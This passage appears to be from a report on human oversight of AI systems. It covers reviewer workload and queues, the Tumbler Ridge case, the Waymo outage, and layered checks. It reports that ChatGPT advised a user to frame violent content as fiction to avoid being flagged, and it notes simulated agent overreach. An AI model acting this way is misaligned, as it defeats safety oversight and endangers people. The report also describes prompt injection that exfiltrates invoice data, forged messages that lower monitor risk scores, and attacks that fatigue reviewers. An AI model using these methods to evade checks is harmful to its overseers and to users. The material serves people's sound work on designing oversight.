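When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

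These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The print shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

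Article 14 covers information, competence and authority fairly well, but it gives less attention to time. It lists what a reviewer must be *able* to do and sets no minimum for how often the reviewer succeeds. A permission prompt with a clear "no" button could satisfy much of the list, and Anthropic's testers had such a choice. "Trust and Transparency in AI" notes that the Act leaves AI providers a lot of room to interpret it. A provider that took the Act's word "effectively" seriously could plant known errors in a trial and publish the share that reviewers caught.

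### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

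Here the trigger had worked and people had examined the case, so the remaining question was when a company should report a user. OpenAI's threshold was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said the account had not appeared to meet that threshold. It also said it tries not to report too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting raises privacy concerns.

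#### Judgement or authority

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and some urged the company to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2026). The victims' families, the province and others have since sued OpenAI, claiming that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

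Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province alleges the company's leadership refused that advice. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that other lawsuits blame OpenAI's global affairs team, a claim the company denies. No court has tested these allegations.

According to OpenAI's website, as quoted by CP24 (2026), reviewers could ban accounts, and the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat. If the allegations are true, the reviewers recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. OpenAI could address that by letting reviewers contact the police directly, or by requiring anyone who overrules them to record the reasons. If OpenAI's account is right, the case fell below the threshold, and OpenAI would need to change the threshold.

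It may also have been hard to tell a plan from a fantasy. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the user had discussed a possible attack on a shopping mall. She later told the chatbot that she had named a real mall and herself as the attacker, but claimed that the scenario wasn't real. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company uses human reviewers to look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, because automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user intends.

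#### Where to set the threshold

Chow's rule helps to separate the facts from the values in this dispute. Suppose that a mistaken report costs 1 unit, an attack costs 10,000, and a report about somebody who is planning an attack has a 10% chance of preventing it. Reporting is then worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above

1 / (0.1 × 10,000) = 0.1%

With these invented numbers, OpenAI should call the police even if 99.8% of the people it reports are harmless. A test of "imminent and credible" risk requires a much higher chance than 0.2% that the person is dangerous.

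Someone who cares more about privacy could reply that a mistaken report does much more harm than one unpleasant visit. With hundreds of millions of users, frequent reports might stop people in distress from telling anyone, or any chatbot, what they are thinking. If each mistaken report did 100 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 10%. A reviewer can't settle this disagreement by reading the conversation more carefully. Someone has to choose how many mistaken visits are acceptable for each attack prevented, and it isn't obvious that a private company should make that choice alone.

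O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. If OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would report it under the new criteria. In April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, according to Geo News' *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026).

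The letter dates the work with experts to "several months" before it was written, so some of that work probably came before the shooting. It doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria again. Inspection after the fact is useful for this, since the company still had a record of the decision and a new standard to judge it by.

#### After the ban

The ban, seemingly a cautious middle course between doing nothing and calling the police, did not contain the risk because the user opened a second account. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but found this account only after the police had made the attacker's name public. Mother Jones reports that she used it until the day of the attack, and that the chatbot had advised her to present violent content as fiction so that OpenAI's systems wouldn't flag it.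 More careful human review could not have helped with the second account, because it never reached a reviewer.

An appeal couldn't have helped either. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, which protects people it bans by mistake, but the children at the school didn't know that anyone had made a decision affecting them.

Courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn the police. The plaintiffs rely on a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient was a danger to somebody else. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), nobody has applied that duty to an AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech.

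OpenAI is also trying to keep thousands of the user's messages out of public view, McIntyre reports. It is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Without the messages and the reviewers' notes, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers faced an ambiguous case or recognised a clear one and couldn't get anyone to act.

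## Workload, delay and surges in human review

A bookkeeper who gets one unusual invoice a day can take her time over it, but a company whose AI agents take a million actions a day has to hire enough people to review everything its checks flag, nearly all of which will be harmless.

### A million actions a day

Suppose that 100 of the million actions are harmful. Both volumes are invented. The check has the error rates that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's two-stage classifier, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, and every flagged action goes to a person. The number of flagged actions is

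999,900 × 0.004 + 100 × 0.83 ≈ 4,083

Of them, 83, or 2%, are harmful. If each review takes five minutes, one person can review 96 cases in an eight-hour day without breaks, so the company needs about 43 reviewers. Each reviewer sees about two harmful actions a day.

With the fast first stage alone (8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses), the check flags about 85,085 actions a day and the company needs about 886 reviewers. They would receive about ten more harmful actions each day, which works out to roughly 81 extra reviewers for each additional harmful action. A typical reviewer would see a harmful action only once every nine or ten working days.

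The workload depends almost entirely on false alarms. If the agents took half as many harmful actions, 50 a day, the two-stage check would still flag about 4,041 cases, 1% fewer. Halving the false-alarm rate would cut the team from 43 people to about 22.

The reviewers will also make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of the harmful actions they see, they will miss about 17 of the 83 that reach them. The check misses another 17, which the reviewers never see, so about a third of the harmful actions go ahead even with 43 full-time reviewers.

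### Alert loads in security centres

Cybersecurity teams have struggled with heavy review workloads for years. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. It also reports that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout.

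These figures are second-hand, and burnout does not measure missed attacks. But the workload would limit how much attention each alert gets. A centre with 3,000 alerts a day would need about 31 analysts to give each alert five minutes. With ten analysts, each alert gets about a minute and a half, assuming no breaks. Repetition can also reduce attention. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue" among Claude Code users, who over time stop paying close attention to the permission prompts they approve.

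Five minutes may also be too short to review an AI agent's decision. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a bank uses AI agents to sign up new clients. When a check flags a case, the reviewer has to work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice at sorting alerts.

### How a queue builds up

Decisions can be slow even when there are enough reviewers for the average workload. Suppose one reviewer can review an average of 12 cases an hour and takes them in the order they arrive. Cases arrive at random, averaging λ an hour, and some take much longer to review than others.

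Let *W* be the average time in hours from a case's arrival to the decision. If λ cases arrive each hour and each stays for *W* hours, there are λW cases in the system on average. A new case has to wait for all of those, and then for its own review, at 1/12 of an hour each:

W = (λW + 1)/12

W = 1/(12 − λ)

This is the standard single-server queue model. It also gives the chance that a decision takes more than an hour.

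| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Chance of waiting over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 61% |

Going from 11 cases an hour to 11.5 adds less than 5% to the work but doubles the average time from a case's arrival to its decision. The reviewer can't save idle time for later, so every cluster of arrivals creates a backlog, and a reviewer who is nearly always busy takes a long time to clear it. At 12 cases an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

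The model overstates the delay when cases take similar amounts of time to review. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average delay at 11 cases an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. A large team that shares one queue also has shorter delays, because any free reviewer can take the next case. If the 4,083 cases arrived at a steady average rate through the working day, all 43 reviewers could be busy 99% of the time and still reach a decision in about 15 minutes on average. But if one reviewer were ill, the team would fall behind by about six cases an hour.

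### Actions that cannot wait

Suppose the print shop's $4,100 paper bill joins a queue like this one an hour before the bank stops taking payments. The last column of the table then shows the chance that the reviewer decides too late, and the bill may go unpaid even though the reviewer would have approved it.

Each question sent to reviewers also lengthens the wait for other cases in the queue. In the model, when 11 cases arrive an hour, each additional case adds about 12 hours of waiting in total, 11 of them to other cases. At 9 an hour, it adds about 1 hour and 20 minutes. Under Chow's rule, a system should therefore ask for review less readily when reviewers are busy, so more errors go ahead without review on those days.

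Zabolotnii proposes that a system check reviewers' capacity before relying on them. In one of his examples, an agent prepares a medication order that needs a clinician's approval. Before requesting it, the system checks whether a qualified clinician can answer within the deadline, given the current queue. If not, it holds the order or stops. A patient who needs the medicine may not be able to wait, however, and the proposal has been tested only on synthetic cases.

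### When many systems ask at once

The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but they don't when one event makes many systems uncertain at once. For example, if a bank changed the format of its account numbers, every invoice the next morning would look suspicious.

Suppose the reviewer normally gets 9 cases an hour and 60 extra arrive at once. She has spare capacity for only 3 an hour, so the backlog takes about 20 working hours to clear, and a forged invoice may be anywhere in it.

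#### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went out over a large area. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had 829 cars in that area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply. On an ordinary day, the reply usually comes promptly.

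Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports a "concentrated spike" in these confirmation requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting on streets that were already congested. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

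Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) gives the timing. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Over the day, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

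KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Both seem to give the number of stops as the number of cars.

Waymo had designed a safe holding state for a single car. One car waiting at a junction for a minute is a nuisance, but hundreds waiting at once can block streets that ambulances use. If 300 cars requested help at the same time and 20 remote workers each took a minute per answer, the last car would wait 15 minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published its staffing for that evening.) A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

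#### A second queue on the telephone

The city's emergency dispatchers then also had to wait on hold. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), they made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one took 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

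A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. San Francisco's mayor ended up texting blocked locations to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new trips did not free the cars that were already stuck. The city expects its count to be too low because staff put more urgent work ahead of writing reports.

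The queue for confirmations can't explain every blocked street. A Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at about 2.20 pm, well before requests surged. The hotline had also failed before. One afternoon in June 2025, dispatchers called five times without an effective response and got one only after the mayor sent a text.

#### What Waymo and California changed

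Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. The company's director of product management says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote staff about dark signals.

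This prevents the surge, because one person's knowledge of the power cut replaces hundreds of separate requests for confirmation. The risk is that cars will cross without a human check when traffic is most disorderly. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without one. But a person may have confirmed some of those crossings first, and the cars presumably requested confirmation at the harder junctions.

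Waymo also told the city's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say by how much. KQED reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. SFCTA, describing the same hearing, reports that Waymo declined to disclose details including the ratio of operators to cars.

In its filing, Waymo argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator needed to address. But in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman says regulators should require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

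California has since tightened its rules, which now include a 30-second response time for calls from first responders, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. San Francisco had asked for more, including emergency plans that scale with fleet size. The fleet has grown to over 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

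### Remedies and what they cost

#### Priority queues

A reviewer can take urgent cases before routine ones. Suppose one of the 11 cases that arrive each hour is urgent, and the reviewer takes it as soon as she finishes the case in hand. In the queue model, she then finishes urgent cases about 10 minutes after they arrive, on average, instead of 60, and routine ones after 65.

The benefit of priority shrinks as more people mark their cases urgent. If six of the 11 cases have priority, urgent cases take about 14 minutes and routine ones nearly two hours. Priority would also have done little for Waymo's cars if most of them were sending the same request with the same urgency. And somebody has to decide what counts as urgent, so a harm that nobody foresaw may wait in the routine queue.

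Companies can apply the same idea when choosing what to monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend closer monitoring for an agent that checks loan applications than for one that summarises meetings. This is sensible as long as someone still samples the meeting summaries occasionally, because the risk rating may be wrong.

#### Limits on how fast a system may act

A company can also slow its agents to a rate its reviewers can handle. The two-stage check sends about 0.41% of actions to a person, so to keep one reviewer at 9 cases an hour, the company would have to limit its agents to about 2,200 actions an hour. It loses some of the speed it bought the agents for, but the queue stays short.

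Requests for review can surge even under a fixed limit on actions, because the share of actions flagged can jump. Adding a limit on unanswered requests helps. For instance, the print shop's assistant could stop preparing new payments once ten are waiting for approval, and Waymo could send fewer cars into an area when unanswered requests from that area start to accumulate.

Waymo said it had tracked a storm in November 2026 and reduced its fleet in advance (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Some cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and the company paused the whole service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck, but it also leaves people without transport in bad weather.

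#### Reserve staff

Adding a second reviewer would clear the backlog of 60 cases in about 4 hours instead of 20. But the company has to pay her, or at least keep her available, even on days when nothing goes wrong. Strict response times make this more expensive. If one person answers a hotline and calls last five minutes, about 8% of callers will find the line busy even when calls average only one an hour. Meeting a 30-second limit reliably therefore takes several people who spend most of the day waiting.

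Reserve reviewers also need to know the work. Staff borrowed from sales, for example, may not recognise a forged invoice. Companies can save money by sharing a pool of reviewers, as long as they don't all have emergencies on the same day. A regional power cut or a fault in a widely used model could easily cause emergencies at all of them at once.

#### Stopping by default

Stopping when no reviewer is available does little harm if the action is a payment that can wait until Monday. But Waymo's cars blocked the streets because they stopped by default. The company needed a better way to stop them, and eventually had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

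Developers therefore have to consider what happens when every copy of a system stops at once. A car should pull over to the kerb before it requests help, if it can do so safely. An assistant that serves thousands of shops should be able to pause only payments, so that a fault in the payment check doesn't also stop it from answering customers at every shop.

#### Keeping people able to work without the system

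When a system stops, somebody may have to do its work by hand, and people lose skills they don't practise. Airline pilots have to keep practising manual flying for this reason, even though automation does much of the routine work. In a chemical plant, separate safety equipment can shut down a unit whatever its AI controller does, but running the unit manually afterwards takes operators who know how, and new staff may never have done it.

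It is unclear how quickly this happens with AI agents in offices, but it could happen at the print shop within a year. Before the shop had an assistant, the bookkeeper knew which suppliers gave a discount for early payment and which often sent the wrong total. If the assistant pays nearly all the bills, she gradually forgets this and never learns the habits of new suppliers. She would then be slower at paying bills in an emergency and probably worse at spotting a strange one in normal times.

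The owner can test this by turning the assistant off for one morning a month and having the bookkeeper pay the bills herself. The shop loses some time, and the bookkeeper may make a few mistakes that the assistant would have avoided. The owner should record how long the work takes and whether the bookkeeper still has the logins and supplier details she needs. San Francisco wants driverless car companies and emergency services to hold similar exercises, trying out their plans together on paper and, where the city asks for it, on the road.

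## Routing, escalation and human review compared

The print shop's bookkeeper has limited time, so the owner has to decide which doubtful cases the bookkeeper should review and which can go to another model or wait for a quick reply by phone. These three fallbacks differ in several ways that affect the choice.

| | Routing | Escalation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds | As long as the decider takes to reply | Minutes of work per case, plus the time in the queue |
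| Volume | Almost unlimited | Low, because frequent questions lead to approval by habit | Just under 100 five-minute cases per reviewer per day |
| Unfamiliar harms | Poor, since the second model usually has the same records | Good if something triggers the question and the decider knows the missing fact | Good if the reviewer knows the business, and samples and appeals can reach cases that nothing flagged |
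| Need for a named category | Usually | No, since size or novelty can trigger a question | No |
| Effect on honest users | A weaker or slower answer | Interruption and delay | Longer delay and some loss of privacy, but a way to appeal |
| Ability to undo | None once the user has the answer | Rarely needed, since the action hasn't happened | Before the action, prevention; afterwards, only refunds and corrections |
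| Who answers for the outcome | The company that set up the router | Whoever replied, if the question gave them enough information | The reviewer, and whoever set her workload and authority |

The columns can overlap. If the owner answers an escalated question without opening the invoice, the shop still has to wait for the answer but gets little of the protection of human review.

### Three requirements and one dangerous request

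The gate and its judge handle most of the enforcement of R3, which forbids sending personal data to unapproved recipients. If the judge is unsure about an email, a more capable model can reread it within seconds, but that helps only if the evidence is in the email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the request is unsafe only because of where the file's contents came from. The print shop would have the same problem if its assistant copied customers' addresses into a file and attached it to an email to a new courier.

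Escalation can handle such cases if the question includes the history. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% for those who also saw the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% for those who saw the same facts organised around the consequence of the action. The difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests also fell, from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the organised version. R3 remains uncovered where neither the judge nor the owner recognises something as personal data, or where the assistant can share a file by a route that the gate doesn't check.

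Routing or escalating a single letter helps very little with R5, which requires the assistant to treat comparable customers alike. Inspection helps more, because the bookkeeper can compare all of a month's reminders to customers who were thirty days late. Koch handles fair supplier ranking in a similar way, with periodic audit reports, a standard template for explanations and a register of exceptions. The developer can also rerun old cases with only the customer's surname changed, to test whether the assistant's treatment changes. But someone must still decide which customers are comparable, and inspection comes too late for a customer who has already received a threat.

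For R6, a router has no signal to act on when the third reminder goes to the dead customer's family. Human review can address this case, but only if a trigger, a random sample or a complaint brings the reminder to the bookkeeper's attention.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in US food-benefit payments, supports reviewing some unflagged cases too. In one version, the AI system flagged every error of the types it could detect. The study's target was reached by 21 jurisdictions when staff reviewed only flagged cases, and by 27 when they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, because those reviews could find types of error that the system couldn't detect. Even with such reviews, the general limits on what the assistant can do will usually be the only protection for the first family harmed by an unforeseen mistake.

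Suppose somebody asks a general-purpose assistant how to make a virus spread more easily. Developers can specify this harm in advance, so they can train a classifier to recognise it and respond within seconds. Refusal is safer than falling back to a weaker model because the harm could be large. Asking the user for confirmation would be pointless because the user may intend the harm. The developer's staff could review the request, but they would be slow and couldn't tell from its wording what the person intended. People are more useful earlier, when they check a researcher's identity and employer before granting wider access.

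The classifier can still miss requests that hide their purpose or are split into harmless-looking pieces. It also catches some legitimate biology requests, since Anthropic lists virology, toxicology and drug design among the subjects that may trigger a fallback.

### Asking is worth only what the decider catches

Under the rule based on Chow's work, a system should ask a decider when the chance of an error is above c/(hC), where *c* is the cost of asking, *C* is the cost of an error and *h* is the share of errors that the decider catches. *h* can be low even when the trigger works perfectly.

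*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. In one arrangement, a model chose which actions needed approval. It escalated all seven, but participants approved them 46% of the time.

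The table shows how the threshold changes with *h* if an error costs 100 units and asking costs 2.

| Decider | Share of errors caught | Ask when the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 2% |
| Volunteers with organised evidence (Hossain and colleagues) | 76% | 2.6% |
| Participants whom a model asked about overreach (Yan) | 54% | 3.7% |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 4.4% |
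| Paid testers with permission prompts (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 14.7% |

The groups did different tasks, so the table doesn't rank them by skill. Yan's figure may also be too low, because it counts anyone who approved the lounge pass as having missed an error, even if they wanted the pass. Reviewer performance still clearly affects the threshold. If an action has a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect reviewer is well worth asking, but one who performs like Anthropic's testers costs more than she saves. With the second reviewer, the owner would do better to cap the payment or find someone more careful.

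Better evidence helps, but it takes longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with the organised evidence. If the burden of asking doubles along with the time, from 2 units to 4, the organised version is better only when the chance of an error is above about 6.5%. The ordinary prompt is better between 4.4% and 6.5%, and neither is worthwhile below 4.4%.

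The decider's performance also affects how evaluators should score a check that escalates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several gates on 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. One model judge missed 1.4% of them if sending an action to a person counted as catching it, but 9.8% if it didn't. Changing this scoring rule reversed five of the study's conclusions. If the person caught 13.6% of the actions the judge sent, the real miss rate would be about 8.7%, much worse than the 1.4% measured under the more lenient rule.

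### When layers miss the same cases

If no single check is good enough, the owner can use several, an approach that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls defence in depth. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss only 1% if their failures are independent.

Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers gives an idea of how independent a person and a classifier are. People blocked only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, Anthropic reports. That is 5.2%, against 13.6% of the commands overall. The people and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same cases, and adding the person made little difference:

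classifier alone: 116 / 1,053 = 11.0% missed

classifier and person: 110 / 1,053 = 10.4% missed

prediction if independent: 11.0% × 86.4% = 9.5% missed

If every tester's result were a separate trial, an overlap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the evidence would be weaker if many testers saw the same few.

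The overlap makes human review even less worthwhile. For commands that the classifier has already allowed, *h* is 5.2%, which raises the threshold for asking from 14.7% to about 39%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person would have to review about 175,000 actions to stop one dangerous action that auto mode had let through. So the owner needs to measure *h* on the cases that reach the reviewer, which may be harder than average.

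Face recognition shows a similar effect. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that people could catch many cases where an algorithm had wrongly matched two different people. But their detection rate fell by more than half at the algorithm's strictest setting, presumably because the remaining errors involved people who looked very alike. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in breast screening, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI, and proposes that hospitals compare the errors of doctors and models on the same cases before assuming that one will catch what the other misses.

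People's mistakes don't always overlap this much with models' mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could spot fake legal evidence among 999 images. The correlation between people and any one model in which images they got right was 0.26 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they were right and wrong on exactly the same images. Between the models, it was 0.66 to 0.84. For that task, a person is a more independent check on a model than another model is.

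Yang found that two kinds of automatic check can also fail almost independently. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and a model judge missed 10.5%, counting escalations as catches. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, nearly five times the prediction, and using judges from different companies helped little. But the rules missed 52.9% of unfamiliar cases about cloud systems, so even if their failures were independent of a judge's, they would let through about half of what the judge missed. The study also did not include attacks adapted to get past the checks.

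*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an earlier case of this problem in programming. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task.

Shared causes of failure limit what extra layers can guarantee. Let γ be the highest probability of an event that makes the layers fail together, and let each ε be the highest miss rate of one layer when no such event occurs. If the layers are otherwise independent, *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards, implies that

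chance that all layers miss ≤ γ + ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

If γ, the probability of an event that defeats every layer at once, is 1%, three layers that each miss 10% have a combined limit of 1.1%. Adding seven more layers lowers the limit only to just over 1%. An attacker could cause such an event by planting a message that fools the classifier and gives the reviewer a misleading summary. Casper and Mindermann cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

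### The dispute over the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default because it thinks a classifier should handle routine approvals. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. On this view, people should spend their time on whole plans, which they reject far more often than single commands, and on high-stakes changes.

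Other companies also use tiers. According to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI designed its web-browsing agent Operator to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's service for building agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details or add information as well as approve or refuse it.

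The opposing view is that some decisions need a responsible person even where a classifier is more accurate. One reason is authority. For example, a model can predict whether a folder's owner would agree to delete it, but only the owner can give permission. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also gives human authority as a reason for oversight, along with contextual judgement and the need to clarify what the user wants.

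Another reason is that a classifier's approval offers no protection when the classifier is wrong. Zabolotnii proposes letting a model's score restrict an agent but never authorise a consequential action. Such an action would first have to pass fixed checks and, where the policy requires it, get a person's approval. He cites a research system that held any action with a risk score of at least 3 out of 10 until a person decided. A forged user message cut the average score of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold of 3.

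Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In an earlier comment, he was unconvinced by AI-based defences against planted instructions because the defences don't behave the same way every time.

Much of this dispute is empirical. Researchers could measure how many dangerous commands developers catch in their own projects and how many dangerous steps they notice in a plan. They could also give the same ambiguous requests to auto mode and to the users who wrote them, since those users know what they meant. If the users caught most of the unauthorised actions, the case for asking them would be much stronger.

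Other disagreements are about values. Suppose a classifier would wrongly send 3% of overdue accounts to debt collection and a careful bookkeeper would wrongly send 5%. An owner who leaves the decision to the bookkeeper accepts two more mistakes per 100 overdue accounts so that someone can explain each decision and answer for it. No experiment can settle whether that is worthwhile. It also matters that the customers, not the owner, suffer from the extra mistakes.

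Evidence can still show how much is lost by upholding a value. In Anthropic's test, relying on the testers would have let through 910 dangerous commands, compared with 116 for auto mode. Requiring an approval also doesn't ensure that a person takes responsibility. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy claims.

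Feeling in control isn't good evidence of protection either. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money. They set 81% of the rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. They let more overreach through than the other groups but felt about as much in control.

The evidence favours automation for routine single commands. The case for a responsible person is stronger for rare decisions that could seriously harm somebody, such as taking a customer to court. The shop makes so few of these that it can give the bookkeeper the time and documents she needs.

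### Questions for assigning a requirement

Koch's method has the organisation write down, for every control, who is acting, what the action affects, when the control applies, what it decides, what evidence to keep and who is accountable. The method then places the control in the system's design, a runtime check, human escalation or a later audit. It doesn't ask how many errors the person at the end catches. An owner who also wants to take that into account can ask these questions in order, bearing in mind that one requirement may need several mechanisms:

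1. Can the system do its job without the ability to cause this harm? If so, remove the ability.
2. Can a program tell from recorded facts, before the action, whether it would break the requirement? If so, put the rule in a gate.
3. If the answer depends on meaning, does the harm have a name, and are there enough examples to train and test a judge? If so, use the judge to flag cases.
4. With the same information, would another model handle a flagged case better, or give a malicious user less? If so, route it. If any help would be too dangerous, refuse.
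5. Does somebody have the missing fact or the authority to consent, and can the system wait safely? If so, escalate to that person, unless the check exists to guard against them.
6. What share of errors does that person catch among the cases that reach them? If the chance of an error is below c/(hC), improve the evidence, choose another decider or limit the damage instead of asking.
7. Does the harm show only across many cases, or in cases that nothing would flag? If so, have somebody inspect groups of similar cases and a random sample, and give the people affected a way to appeal.
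8. Should a person answer for this decision even at some cost in accuracy? If so, name the person and give them the time, information and authority to refuse.
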